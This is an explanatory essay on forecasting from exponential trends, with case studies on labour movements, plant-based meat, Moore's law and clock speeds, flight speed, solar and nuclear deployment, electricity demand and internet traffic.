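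The surge followed a successful strike in 1885 on the Wabash Railroad, after which its owner, the financier Jay Gould, agreed to meet the Knights' leader, Terence Powderly. Workers elsewhere concluded that the Knights could win against even the most powerful employers, and joined. In March 1886 some 200,000 railroad workers began another strike against Gould's lines, and by early May they had lost. On 4 May someone threw a bomb at a labour rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square. The police crackdown and public hostility that followed hurt the Knights too, although Powderly disowned the men convicted over the bombing.

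The organisation gave new members little reason to stay once it started losing. Its dues were too low to pay for long strikes, and many members had joined for immediate help with their own employer rather than the Knights' broader aims. Powderly disliked strikes and ordered 20,000 meat packers to abandon one they were close to winning. Skilled workers could leave for the new American Federation of Labor, which organised them by trade. As with the Mormon converts who soon stopped attending, the number who joined was a poor predictor of how many would stay.

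In *Positive Feedback in Collective Mobilization* (2003), the sociologist Michael Biggs studied the strikes for an eight-hour day that swept American cities in May 1886. He argues that the usual outside causes cannot explain the size of the wave, and that in Chicago much of the growth came from positive feedback, in which each strike made further strikes more likely. A strike has a better chance of success when many other workers are on strike, so every group that walked out gave the next group more reason to follow. Success elsewhere also inspired workers who had assumed resistance was hopeless.

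Positive feedback of this kind can produce exponential growth, because the more people take part, the more they draw in. It can also work in reverse. If workers join because others are joining and winning, a major defeat removes both reasons to join. Nobody could have seen this weakness in the membership figures up to early 1886, because membership can grow just as fast when people join for the victories as when they join for life.

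In *Strikes as Forest Fires* (2005), Biggs compared the sizes of strikes in late nineteenth-century Chicago and Paris. Most were small and a few were enormous, with no typical size in between. Forest fires follow the same pattern. The same spark may burn one tree or a whole forest, depending on how close together the trees are. If strikes spread the same way, their early growth is a poor guide to their final size.

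### Replacing meat

Some campaigners have offered a better product instead of trying to persuade everyone. Patrick Brown, a biochemist who founded the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods in 2011, aimed to replace animals in food production by 2035. He said this would require the company's output to roughly double every year. Doubling every year from 2020 to 2035 would multiply output by about 33,000.

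In de Beer's terms, this projection described a goal, so missing the projected path would not by itself make Brown a bad forecaster. The projection also didn't seem unrealistic at the time. Impossible Foods is private and does not publish full accounts, but its main rival, Beyond Meat, does. Beyond Meat's revenue at least doubled every year, from $16 million in 2016 to $33 million in 2017, $88 million in 2018 and $298 million in 2019.

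The doubling stopped immediately afterwards. Beyond Meat's revenue peaked at $465 million in 2021, then fell to $326 million in 2024 and about $275 million in 2025. If it had kept doubling after 2019, it would have reached about $19 billion in 2025, about 70 times its actual revenue. Beyond Meat never promised this, and a company can lose customers to competitors, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how far the industry is from Brown's path. But total American retail sales of plant-based meat also fell, from $1.4 billion in 2020 to about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. Impossible Foods could not have doubled its American retail sales every year for long in a shrinking market.

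First-time buyers can make sales grow very quickly while shops and restaurants are still adding a product. Later growth depends on repeat purchases, and plant-based meat usually cost more than the meat it was meant to replace. A social movement may be able to ask its supporters to pay extra or accept a worse taste, but a company that wants to replace all meat also has to win over people who do not share its aims.

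In *Rethinking Food and Agriculture 2020–2030* (2019), Catherine Tubb and Tony Seba of the think tank RethinkX predicted that by 2030 the number of cows in the United States would fall by half and the cattle industry would be all but bankrupt. Their forecast relied mainly on precision fermentation, which uses microbes to make specific proteins such as those in milk. By their account, the cost of making one such protein had fallen from $1 million per kilogram in 2000 to about $100, and would fall below $10 by 2025. They expected cheap proteins to displace animal products one ingredient at a time, so the industry would collapse well before consumers stopped eating steak.

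The US Department of Agriculture counted about 95 million cattle at the start of 2019 and about 86 million at the start of 2026, a fall of 9%. For the herd to be half its 2019 size by the start of 2030, it would now have to shrink by about 14% a year. Tubb and Seba expected the decline to speed up, but a drop that steep in four years looks very unlikely.

The fall so far is also weak evidence for their theory. Drought and high feed costs led ranchers to sell off breeding cattle. Because the animals have become heavier, the country produced about as much beef in 2024 as in 2019. Beef prices reached record highs in 2025, whereas losing customers to cheaper proteins should have put downward pressure on them.

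## Technical performance: transistors, clock speed and flight speed

The best-known exponential projection of technical performance is Moore's law, which concerns the number of components on a computer chip. It has held, in one version or another, for about sixty years. Clock speeds also rose for decades alongside it but stalled in the mid-2000s, and the speed record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976.

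### Moore's projection

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a chip should have to make each one as cheap as possible. Putting more on a chip spread the cost of the silicon and packaging, but it also raised the chance that a defect would ruin the whole chip. The cost per component was lowest at about 50 components in 1965. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 by 1975.

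Moore drew his trend line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Mollick (2006), who interviewed him, reports that the last point was a product Fairchild had not yet released.

Moore's projection for 1975 was roughly right, though its accuracy depends on which chip one counts. His own data point for that year was a 16,384-bit charge-coupled device, a new type of memory chip, which fitted his line well. But these memories soon failed because they were too sensitive to natural background radiation. The ordinary memory chip of the same capacity went on sale in 1976, a year late. It had one transistor and one capacitor per bit, or about 33,000 components plus some control circuits, which was about half the number Moore had projected. That is still very close for a projected increase of more than a thousandfold.

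Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold growth in the number of components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better design, which wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but so little wasted space was left that better design could add at most another factor of four. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

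The new rate was right, but the slowdown came sooner than he expected, so the actual counts fell below his curve. Extending the old rate would have been far less accurate. Doubling every year from 65,000 components in 1975 gives 2.2 trillion in 2000, about 50,000 times the 42 million transistors in the Pentium 4, the desktop processor Intel released that year.

### Several laws under one name

Mollick argues that Moore's law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it. It began as a claim about the chip with the lowest manufacturing cost per component, became one about the most complex chips, and by the early 1980s mostly described memory chips. Later versions covered processors and even their speed. Moore's 1975 graph also had no points for 1965 to 1968. He later explained that it was hard to find chips from those years that came close to the potential limit. Leaving them out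 made sense for a graph of what factories could do, but it hid a period when actual products fell below the line.

In the popular version of Moore's law, chips double every 18 months, but none of the authors Mollick spoke to could trace that figure to a source. He found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Over thirty years, the 18-month rate would produce about a millionfold increase, compared with about 15,000-fold at the 26-month rate.

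A two-year doubling time fits transistor counts in processors well. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Patrick Gelsinger of Intel calculated that transistor counts in the company's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since its first, the 4004 of 1971. Extending a two-year doubling from the 4004's 2,300 transistors gives about 218 billion in 2024. Nvidia's B200 processor, announced that year, has 208 billion. But the B200 is two chips joined in one package, with 104 billion transistors each, so the projection is about twice too high if single chips are counted. It could also be called far too low, since Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors. That chip takes up most of a silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips or more.

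Density, meaning transistors per unit area, avoids this problem. Since 2017, Nvidia's largest chips have been close to the maximum size that standard equipment can print. Their transistor count rose from 21 billion that year to 80 billion in 2022 and 104 billion in 2024, doubling about every three years. Density is therefore still growing exponentially, but more slowly than Moore's doubling every two years, and chipmakers have needed far more researchers to keep it growing.

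Cost per transistor is the measure closest to Moore's original argument. In 1965 he expected the cost of each component to fall by 90% within five years. Manufacturers do not publish these costs, so it is much harder to tell whether this version of the law still holds.

### A forecast that became a target

Moore's law also lasted because chipmakers planned around it. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, masks and test equipment, mostly from different companies. A supplier that is ready too early has no customers, and one that is late can delay the others. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps, which set out how small a chip's features should be in each future generation and when that generation was due. Each supplier could then invest in what was needed with some confidence that the others would do the same. Intel (2004) described its goal as a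 new manufacturing process every two years, "in accordance with Moore's Law".

Before the roadmaps, competition had forced chipmakers to keep a similar pace. Mollick describes how American firms ran into delays around 1980 when they tried to use experimental techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips. In earlier years, the whole generation of chips would have come out late, but this time Japanese firms had upgraded their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years ahead of most American rivals. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for this kind of memory. Early producers could also cut costs as their volumes grew, so a firm that fell behind had to sell at lower prices while its own costs were higher.

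None of this explains the first decade. Moore told Mollick that even in 1975 he did not think anybody was planning their business around his prediction. A shared target is also not enough to make a trend continue, as Intel's plans for clock speed showed.

### Clock speed and the forecasts that were too low

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Intel's 8088 of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz (MHz), or 5 million steps per second. By 2004 the company's fastest chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion. Gruener notes this increase of more than 750 times in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. It works out at about 30% a year.

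For most of that time, forecasters expected too little. In 1989 Intel predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. Gelsinger, who co-wrote the forecast, recalled that it had seemed bold. The transistor count was close, but the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz, six times the 250 MHz in the forecast.

The technology columnist Peter Coffee made a similar mistake in 1995. He extrapolated the compound growth between a 1988 chip and a 1993 chip, and projected that a 2005 processor would run at 870 MHz and cost $790 (Coffee, 2006, *Don't Sell Tech Growth Short*). He warned his audience that this was a bit daring, since many experts thought Intel's basic design was too complex for its clock speed to keep growing so fast. Intel's fastest processor in 2005 ran at 3.8 GHz, and in 2006 Coffee could buy a 2 GHz chip with two processors on it for $320.

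Coffee calculated that he had been almost 12 times too pessimistic about performance for the money. He seems to have overstated his error, because his projection had already assumed three times as much work per clock cycle. Allowing for that, he was about six times too pessimistic. This was still a large underestimate, even though he had extended the trend when others were predicting its end.

### Dennard scaling

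Clock speed could rise for so long because of a relationship described by Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They showed that engineers could shrink a transistor, lower its voltage by the same factor, and get a smaller switch that was also faster and used less energy. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) works through a typical generation, in which lengths shrink by a factor of 1.4:

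- Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Each one switches 1.4 times as fast, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
- The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance (the charge stored per volt) times the square of the voltage. Both capacitance and voltage fall by a factor of 1.4, so the energy falls by 1.4³, to about 36%.

Power per unit area depends on transistor density, clock speed and energy per switch, so it changes by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 0.36, or about 1. The new chip has twice as many transistors running 40% faster, but gives off no more heat. If the voltage stays the same, however, the energy per switch falls only to about 71% of its previous value. Power per unit area then doubles each generation and is 32 times as high after five generations.

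Leakage current stopped the voltage from falling. A switched-off transistor blocks electrons with an energy barrier, but a few always have enough energy to cross it. The threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on, depends on the height of this barrier. Designers had to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistors from becoming slow. Each 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases leakage current about tenfold.

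Threshold voltages had started at around 800 millivolts, where leakage was so small that it could grow tenfold several times without mattering. By the early 2000s, leakage was a noticeable part of a chip's total power. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, found that supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, since that period's 130-nanometre generation. Transistors kept shrinking, with help from new materials, but shrinking them no longer saved as much power as before. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes how the insulating layer inside each transistor had also become so thin that current leaked through it, until manufacturers switched to a hafnium-based material in 2007.

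Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that leakage behaviour did not scale with everything else. So engineers knew about the limit thirty years before it stopped the trend, but they could not tell from this when it would matter.

Clock speeds had also been rising faster than Dennard scaling allowed. Designers divided the work into ever shorter steps, from 60–90 basic switching delays per step in the late 1980s to 12–25 by 2003–2004. Shorter steps made the clock faster even when the transistors were no faster, and increased the heat. Like Moore's clever use of wasted space, shortening the steps could not go on for long, because each step has to do some useful work.

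### Intel's 10 GHz forecasts

Intel made its boldest clock speed forecasts just before the trend ended. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported that the company expected 10 GHz processors with more than 400 million transistors within five to ten years. In February 2001, Intel's Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz and a billion transistors for 2010. That June, Intel (2001) announced that it would be able to build billion-transistor chips approaching 20 GHz in about 2007. In 2002, Gelsinger lowered his forecast for 2010 to 15 GHz, according to IT World Canada.

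The table divides each forecast by the figure for the best Intel processor of the target year. Intel's fastest clock speed stayed around 3.8 GHz from 2004 to 2010.

| Forecast | Target year | Transistors, forecast ÷ actual | Clock speed, forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Coffee, 1995 | 2005 | – | 0.23 |
| Intel, December 2000 | 2005–2010 | about 0.5 (in 2007) | 2.6 |
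| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 2010 | 0.9 | 5.3–7.9 |
| Intel, June 2001 | 2007 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Gelsinger, 2002 | 2010 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

Most of the transistor forecasts were within about 20% of the actual figures. The exception was Intel's December 2000 forecast for 2007, which was about half the actual figure, though Intel had said only that there would be more than 400 million transistors. Some clock speed forecasts were four to six times too low and others were as much as eight times too high, although both sets of forecasts concerned the same chips and mostly came from the same company. A trend can end in one measure while it continues in a closely related one, as in 2010, when transistor counts were still growing exponentially but clock speeds were not.

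The 10 GHz forecast required clock speed to grow by between 21% and 46% a year from 1.5 GHz in late 2000, which was slower than the growth of about 48% a year in the 1990s. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* described 8 to 10 GHz as realistic because Intel's previous design had become nearly nine times faster over its lifetime. The Pentium 4 became only about two and a half times faster over its own lifetime.

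Intel had the information to make a better forecast. Gelsinger's 2001 paper showed that if transistor counts, chip sizes and clock speeds kept following their trends while voltage fell only slightly, chips would soon use impossible amounts of power. He wrote that "business as usual" would not work and recommended putting several processors on each chip. Yet he ended the same paper with the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz.

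In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned successor to the Pentium 4 and moved to chips with several processors. Its president, Paul Otellini, told CRN (*Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*) that the company would otherwise have "run into a power wall", since it could not ship desktop processors that used 150 watts. That October Intel abandoned its 4 GHz Pentium 4. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) still forecast that Intel would pass 4 GHz in 2006, but its mainstream chips did not reach that speed until the 2010s. In 2024 its fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, an increase of about 2.5% a year since 2004.

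A 10 GHz processor was not physically impossible. Leakage falls at low temperatures, and enthusiasts have run Intel processors at over 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium. But the National Research Council notes that the cost of such cooling usually far outweighs the gains. Clock speeds therefore depended both on how much transistors leak at a given voltage and temperature and on how much heat, noise and expense customers would accept.

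Chipmakers also had a better alternative to raising clock speeds, which was to use several simpler processors. These could do more work for the same power, provided that programmers could divide up the task. The Council cites an estimate that, built with the same technology, the Pentium 4's design was about six times as fast as that of Intel's 486, from 1989, but used 23 times the power. Gelsinger had also forecast a trillion operations per second by 2010. Graphics chips passed that mark in 2008 by running hundreds of simple processors side by side, at clock speeds below 1 GHz.

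### Flight speed

The speed record for aircraft followed an exponential trend for about half a century. It rose from 204 km/h in 1913 to 755 km/h in 1939 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. The average increase was 5.5% a year, and the rate was similar before and after 1939. Extending that rate from 1965 gives about 88,000 km/h in 2026, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The record is still 3,530 km/h, set by an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane in July 1976, so the extrapolation is about 25 times too high.

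Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the smooth trend in flight speed as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and the record for piston-engined planes has risen by only about 100 km/h since 1939. Jet engines do not have this problem, but at around three times the speed of sound the incoming air heats up so much as it slows down that it can damage the engine. A forecaster in 1939 who knew only about propellers would have predicted the end of the trend too early, while one in 1965 who expected another new engine to continue it would also have been wrong.

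The next technology, the rocket plane, already existed. The American X-15 carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, about twice the later SR-71 record. Rockets carry their own oxygen instead of taking in air, but the X-15 had to be dropped from a bomber and its engine ran for less than two minutes. In 2004 an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound for about ten seconds.

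Physics made flight above 3,500 km/h difficult and expensive, but not impossible. Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the trend toward faster flight to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's work, and missiles did not need a pilot. The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers at about 2,200 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but it used a lot of fuel, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

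Forecasters in the 1960s expected demand for faster flight. The economist John Kay looked back at a 1967 report in which the Hudson Institute, a think tank, used past trends to list innovations that would "almost certainly" arrive by 2000. The list included giant supersonic jets, personal flying platforms and travel between planets, but Kay pointed out that crossing the Atlantic took about as long in 1999 as in 1969. The report's forecasts for electronics were much better, though they left out miniaturisation and had people using terminals connected to a huge central computer.

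As with chips, how well the trend held depends on the measure. If spacecraft count, the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 km/h in 1969, a speed the aircraft trend would not have reached until about 2011. Airliners have cruised at around 900 km/h since the late 1950s, so by that measure progress stopped before the SR-71 first flew. But the number of airline passengers grew from about 310 million in 1970 to 4.5 billion in 2019, an average of 5.6% a year, almost exactly the rate at which the speed record had once grown.

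## Deployment and use: solar power, nuclear power, internet traffic and electricity demand

The International Energy Agency (IEA) underestimated solar power for about two decades, while the US Atomic Energy Commission overestimated nuclear power about tenfold. Both were forecasting how much of a technology people would build and use, which depends on prices, government policy and total demand as well as on what engineers can achieve.

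### The IEA's solar outlooks

For most of the 2010s, the central scenario in the IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* was the New Policies Scenario. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes it as a world in which governments keep their current policies and renew any that expire. Koomey's colleague Auke Hoekstra charted the solar projections from successive editions and found that each time, the IEA took the latest figure for new solar capacity and held it roughly constant for decades. By the next edition the real figure had risen, so the IEA raised its starting point and drew another flat line.

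Yearly additions of solar capacity kept compounding, from about 50 gigawatts (GW) in 2015 to more than 600 GW in 2025. If they had stayed constant, total capacity would have grown only linearly.

| IEA outlook | What it projected | Projected | Actual | Projected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 editions | Added in 2015 | 1–5 GW | 50 GW | 0.02–0.10 |
| 2010 | Total at end of 2017 | 85 GW | 402 GW | 0.21 |
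| 2010 | Total in 2024 | 180 GW | about 2,280 GW | 0.08 |
| 2012 | Average added per year to 2035 | 26 GW | about 207 GW (2012–2025) | 0.13 |

The projections for 2015 come from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) gives the 2010 outlook's figure for 2017. The same outlook's figure for 2024, which the world reached in January 2015, is in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The 2012 projection is in RenewEconomy's *IEA misses the point on solar*, which notes that companies had already installed 27.4 GW in 2011.

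The pattern continued despite years of criticism. The 2018 outlook's central scenario projected that additions would fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), although the world had added about 99 GW in 2017. Counts of additions in 2025 range from 605 GW in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) to 698 GW, which includes about 90 GW of expert estimates for installations missing from confirmed data. The lowest count is about 6.7 times the outlook's projection for 2035.

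Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland examined every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so the agency was not bad at forecasting in general. The IEA's most ambitious scenario in 2022, which works backwards from a climate target, had annual solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040. By the highest count, the world added more than that in 2025.

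### The IEA's defence

The IEA replies that its outlooks contain scenarios rather than forecasts. When a journalist raised the low solar figures in 2015, its executive director, Fatih Birol, said that the projections reflected government support at the time and that the agency would raise them if governments offered more. The current Stated Policies Scenario is similarly based on government policy, including policies that are firmly developed but not yet in force (Evans, 2026, *IEA*).

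This defence would be stronger if the errors had gone in both directions, since governments sometimes cut solar subsidies as well as raising them. But the outlooks were too low year after year. Koomey also points out that constant policies do not imply constant additions, because the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world had kept adding 100 GW a year for twenty years from 2017, total capacity would have grown sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings, and panels would have cost roughly half as much. Projecting constant additions therefore meant assuming that annual sales would not rise even as the price halved.

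The IEA also publishes explicit forecasts for the next few years, and those were too low as well. In 2016 it expected annual additions of renewable capacity to fall from a record 153 GW in 2015 to 131 GW in 2018, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*. The actual figure for 2018 was about 180 GW. In 2020 it forecast 1,092 GW of additions for 2022–2026. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that by 2022 the agency had raised this forecast to about 1,920 GW. According to the IEA's later figures, the world will have added about 2,200 GW in 2024–2026 alone.

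### The fall in 2026

Yearly solar additions are falling for the first time in over a decade. The IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, down 14% from its latest count of 634 GW for 2025, and the research company BloombergNEF expects 556 GW (Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). In August, BloombergNEF had expected 649 GW.

Most of the fall is in China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. In June 2025 the government replaced fixed payments for new solar power with competitive auctions, which made projects less profitable. China's additions in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier (Kizhakedath, 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*). So Birol was right that government policy matters a great deal.

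Growth in yearly solar additions had begun to slow before the fall. It was 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Astral Codex Ten uses the IEA's outlooks to warn against expecting every exponential trend to level off right away, but its claim that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year is wrong.

The IEA expects the world to add 632 GW of solar capacity in 2030, almost exactly as much as in 2025. Its earlier projections of flat additions were too low, which is a reason to suspect that this one is too. In 2018 China cut subsidies and world additions barely grew, but five years later they were more than four times as high. This time, however, BloombergNEF also expects only 658 GW in 2030, and sees several large markets approaching saturation. Solar plants in those markets increasingly have to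 switch off at sunny times to avoid overloading the grid, and the power they do produce sells for less. Solar was much further from these limits in 2018, when the world was adding about 100 GW a year.

### Kurzweil's doublings

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the opposite error. He told Feeney (2011) that solar supplied half a percent of the world's energy and was doubling every two years, so eight more doublings would bring it to 100% in 16 years. He added two more doublings for growing demand and concluded that solar would meet all our energy needs in 20 years, by 2031.

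Kurzweil forecast solar power's share of all the energy people use. His path started at 0.5% in 2011 and doubled every two years, which gives 64% in 2025. Solar supplied about 2% of energy that year, counting fuel for vehicles, heating and industry, so his path was nearly 30 times too high. Solar's share of electricity alone was a little over 8%, and his path was about eight times too high even by that measure.

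Most of this error came from the starting point. Kurzweil's half a percent was roughly solar's share of electricity in 2011, but its share of all energy used was nearer 0.06%, so he started about eight times too high. Solar output then grew 43-fold, from about 65 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2011 to about 2,800 TWh in 2025. Seven doublings would have been a 128-fold increase, so his growth rate added only a factor of three to the error.

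He had made much the same claim in 2008, that solar would grow a thousandfold in 20 years and meet all energy needs. According to Econlib (2008), it would be "very lucky" if solar kept doubling every two years for twenty years. Solar has come close, doubling about every 2.2 years on average since then. But a thousandfold increase from 2008 would bring solar only to about 12,000 TWh, roughly a tenth of the energy the world uses.

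Kurzweil repeated the argument in 2016. Fortune's *Ray Kurzweil solar will dominate energy within 12 years* (2016) reported his figure of 2% for solar's share. If that share had kept doubling every two years, it would have reached about 45% in 2025.

Solar capacity after 14 years was about 12 times what the IEA's 2010 outlook projected. Kurzweil's growth rate overestimated solar output by a factor of three over the same length of time. So he was much closer about how fast solar would grow, though his conclusion about the world's energy was badly wrong.

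### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, projected that the United States would have about 1,000 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. Actual nuclear capacity that year was 98 GW, and the country's total capacity from all sources was only about 810 GW.

The projection looked less extreme at the time. Nuclear capacity had tripled in three years, from 7 GW in 1970 to 23 GW in 1973, and reaching 1,000 GW required growth of only 15% a year. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, most of about 1 GW, and another twenty years of orders at that pace would have been enough to reach the projected capacity.

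Part of the error came from overestimating demand for electricity. Total generating capacity was about 440 GW in 1973. If it had kept growing by 7% a year, as planners then expected, it would have reached about 2,700 GW in 2000, and 1,000 GW of nuclear power would have made up 37% of it. Actual total capacity in 2000 was less than a third of 2,700 GW, and nuclear power's share was 12%. Total capacity and nuclear power's share were each overestimated by a factor of about three, which together account for the tenfold error.

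Nuclear power fell short of the expected share largely because reactors became expensive. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Construction times rose from five or six years for plants finished around 1970 to about twelve for many of those finished in the late 1980s. A utility earns nothing from a reactor until it runs, so each year of delay added interest to its cost, and interest rates were very high by the end of the 1970s.

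Regulation was one cause of the delays. A court decided in 1971 that the Commission had to examine each plant's environmental effects properly before licensing it. Regulators also tightened safety rules as they learned from operating experience, including a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Builders often had to redesign or replace equipment they had already installed. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, regulators required many more changes.

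Reactor orders in the United States had collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending the growth of nuclear power. Utilities ordered 28 reactors in 1974 and only four in 1975, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident added to the cost of the plants still under construction. Nuclear capacity kept growing through the 1980s as those plants opened, long after orders had stopped. A forecaster who looked only at working reactors would have noticed the change more than ten years late.

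Forecasts for nuclear power were still too high much later. The IEA's 2010 outlook projected 470 GW worldwide by the end of 2017. The actual figure was about 353 GW according to DW, or around 390 GW if idle reactors in Japan are included, so the projection was 1.2 to 1.3 times the actual figure. The IEA could not have foreseen the 2011 Fukushima accident, after which Japan shut its reactors. However, the same outlook was also wrong about solar power, where the actual figure was almost five times the projection.

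### Utilities and the 7% rule

American electricity sales had grown by about 7% a year since 1960, and somewhat faster in the 1950s. At that rate sales doubled every ten years, and utilities planned for the doubling to continue. A large power station took up to ten years to plan and build, so utilities had to order capacity for demand that did not yet exist.

Electricity sales were 1,713 TWh in 1973. Another ten years of growth at 7% would have brought them to about 3,370 TWh in 1983, 1.6 times the 2,151 TWh actually sold. By 2000, the extrapolation would have been 3.1 times actual sales. Sales grew by an average of 2.6% a year after 1973.

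For decades, bigger and more efficient power stations had made electricity cheaper, which encouraged people to use more of it. By the late 1960s engineers were running out of ways to improve the stations, and in the 1970s fuel prices jumped. Electricity became more expensive, so customers used it more carefully. Utilities then had to raise prices again to pay for the new stations, which slowed the growth in demand further.

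Utilities were slow to accept the change. In 1974 they expected peak demand to grow by more than 7% a year over the next decade. They lowered the forecast almost every year, but until the early 1980s each new one was still too high. On a chart, the forecasts fan out above actual demand, just as the IEA's solar outlooks fan out below actual deployment. In both cases, the forecasters updated the starting level every year but were much slower to update the growth rate.

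The overbuilding was expensive. Utilities normally kept about 20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but for much of the decade after 1973 they had over 30%. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, began building five reactors and finished only one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest default by an American public body.

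### Internet traffic

In the late 1990s, telecom executives and journalists repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce printed the figure in a 1998 report, and officials at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, made similar claims.

A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, in a year. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko checked the claim that internet traffic was growing this fast. They estimated traffic from network operators' statistics and from the capacity and usage of the main links, and found that it was roughly doubling each year.

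The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic on the main American networks rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, or nearly tenfold a year. The web was new, and millions of people were going online for the first time. Before and after that period, traffic about doubled each year.

| Years after the end of 1996 | Growth if traffic doubles yearly | Growth if it doubles every 100 days | Ratio |
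|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 158 | 39 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,980 | 247 |
| 4 | 16 | 24,800 | 1,550 |

Odlyzko estimated internet traffic at the end of 2000 at 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month. If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1996, it would have reached 37 million terabytes a month, between 1,000 and 1,900 times as much. Every American would have had to use about 400 kilobits a second around the clock, when most people online still had modems with a maximum speed of 56 kilobits a second. Anyone could have done this check in 1998 using the size of the population and the speed of a modem.

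Telecom companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on new networks in the late 1990s, and several built separate fibre-optic lines along the same routes. The bad traffic forecast helped to justify this spending to investors, but cheap credit and each company's hope of taking customers from its rivals also contributed. Meanwhile, engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own signal, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. According to estimates from the early 2000s, less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use. Prices collapsed and many of the builders went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002, though WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud.

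In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko thought internet traffic would probably keep doubling every year for about another decade, but by the mid-2000s growth had slowed to around 50–60% a year. Much of the spare fibre eventually came into use. Investors were right to expect the internet to become enormous, but most of those who paid for the cables lost their money because the growth took too long.

### Fifty billion devices

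The forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020 required much slower growth. Hans Vestberg, then head of Ericsson, gave this figure in 2010. A year later Dave Evans of Cisco estimated that there were 12.5 billion devices in 2010 and projected 25 billion by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020, which meant doubling every five years, or growing about 15% a year. Both companies sold network equipment for connecting devices, so they had a reason to promote a large number.

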